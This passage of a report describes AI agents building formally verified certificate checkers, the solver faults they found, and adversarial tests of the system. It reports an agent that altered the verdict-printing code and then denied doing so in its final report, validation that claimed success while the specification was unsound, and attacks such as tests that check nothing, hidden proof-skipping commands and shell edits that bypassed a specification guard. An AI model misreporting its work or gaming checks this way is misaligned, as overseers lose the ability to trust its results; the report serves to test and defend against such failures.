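The solver z3 wrongly reported that some solvable problems about finite sets had no solution. The answer-set solver clasp sometimes reported a solution as the best when a better one existed. Philipp reported two faults in clasp, and its developers fixed both within three days. z3's developers also closed all three of his reports within three days, two of them with a fix.

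These findings show that a certificate and a separate checker don't help much if nobody has verified the checker. They also show that faults can be mathematically simple. The misread number, for example, would have let a generator "prove" false claims with a valid-looking input and a one-line certificate.

### Where the agents' own work failed

The agents' tests were often a poor guide to whether their work was correct. The most serious problems were in the specification of AIR, an intermediate language that Verus uses between a Rust program and z3. Separate agents reviewed this specification six times, and it failed four of those reviews. The validation program built on it reported complete success every time.

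The reviewers found the problems by constructing counterexamples. One version of the specification contained assumptions that could support false proofs. In the fourth review, two programs split the same text into different symbols, so the system reported a false query as both validated and certified. The agents corrected this, then compared the two programs on one million random inputs and one million modified ones and found no disagreements.

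Philipp's team of agents also found gaps in the tests by making 18 targeted changes to the parser for binary and floating-point numbers. The original tests missed 15 of these changes, including three that made the parser unsound, for example by swapping "greater than" with "greater than or equal to". After the agents added 101 tests, the tests caught all 18 changes.

A checker can have a correct soundness proof and still print the wrong result. In one experiment, an agent swapped the commands that report acceptance and rejection. Verus still verified the program, which now printed "verified" for every rejected certificate. The agents later extended the proof to cover the choice of command, but the few lines that print the message remain unverified.

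Philipp then tested the whole system with attacks. He first instructed autonomous AI agents to deceive it, but their safety training made them refuse or stop. One agent had already changed the code that prints the verdict, but in its final report it denied having created anything. For the main test, he used a fixed list of attacks instead.

| Attack | Tried | Succeeded at first |
|---|---|---|
| False certificates for SAT problems | 5 | 0 |
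| Errors in the translation from Verus to z3 | 39 | 0 |
| Changes to a protected specification | 3 | 2 |
| Hidden commands that skip a proof | 4 | 2 |
| Tests that check nothing | 7 | 7 |
| Changes to the code that prints the verdict | 3 | 3 |

The verified checkers stopped every false certificate, but the software that controlled the agents let 14 of the 61 attacks through. For example, the guard on specifications blocked changes made with an editor but not with ordinary shell commands. After repairs, the system stopped all the attacks on the list. Philipp points out that testing against such a list can't reveal attacks nobody has thought of, and that he retested the repairs with the same attacks they were designed to stop. An agent with enough access to the computer could still disable the guards.

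Users of the finished system must trust Isabelle's kernel and code generator, several compilers, Verus's front end and standard library, the parsers, the output code and the specifications. The project's version of Verus has three known soundness bugs. They don't undermine the certified results, because a checker that doesn't depend on Verus also accepts every certificate.

All the agents also used models from one company, almost always the same model. They worked separately, but they may share blind spots, especially when writing or reviewing specifications. Philipp suggests using a model from a different family for one member of each pair.

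### What would carry over to probabilistic certificates

Philipp's work does not cover probabilistic models, but much of its design would suit them. Agents could write a second verified checker for fixed point certificates in Rust and compare it with the existing one on millions of valid and damaged files. The comparison should include the model parser and output code, since nobody has verified these parts of the MDP checker and Philipp found most of the remaining faults at such boundaries.

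MDP certificates also give an attacker less freedom than Lean proofs do. A Lean proof can introduce new data types and contain programs, and the faults of 2026 involved complicated rules for processing them. A fixed point certificate contains only values, ranks and sometimes a policy. The checker applies the same few tests to every state and never runs instructions from the generator. The model file is a larger target, so the user should not get it and the certificate from the same AI system.

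Some of the arithmetic is already available. Philipp's SMT certificates use Farkas' lemma with exact fractions, as Farkas certificates for MDPs do. In the vehicle example, braking gives the condition x ≥ x/3 + 1/3 for the collision probability. To show that x cannot be below 1/2, a certificate can supply the factor 3/2. Subtracting x/3 from both sides and multiplying by this factor gives

3/2 · 2/3 · x ≥ 3/2 · 1/3, and so x ≥ 1/2.

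The checker only has to confirm this calculation. But Philipp's soundness theorem covers the inequalities, not the claim that they describe a reachability probability. Establishing that claim requires the Isabelle theory of MDPs and a parser for MDP files.

His floating-point checker would be less useful. It supports only rounding to nearest, but sound interval iteration needs rounding up and down. It also lacks an exponential function, which the logarithmic neural certificates require.

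Neural certificates are probably the most vulnerable to search. The learner keeps training until the verifier accepts, so a single rounding error can end the search with an invalid certificate, even if the learner isn't deceptive. The floating-point verifiers described earlier also lack the soundness proofs that protected Philipp's checkers.

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published an AI search for faults in the MDP checker of Chatterjee and colleagues, or a second verified checker for its certificates. Such a search would be easy to score. Researchers could take small MDPs with known exact probabilities, give an AI system the checker's source code, and ask it for certificates of false bounds. Every certificate the checker accepted would expose a fault.
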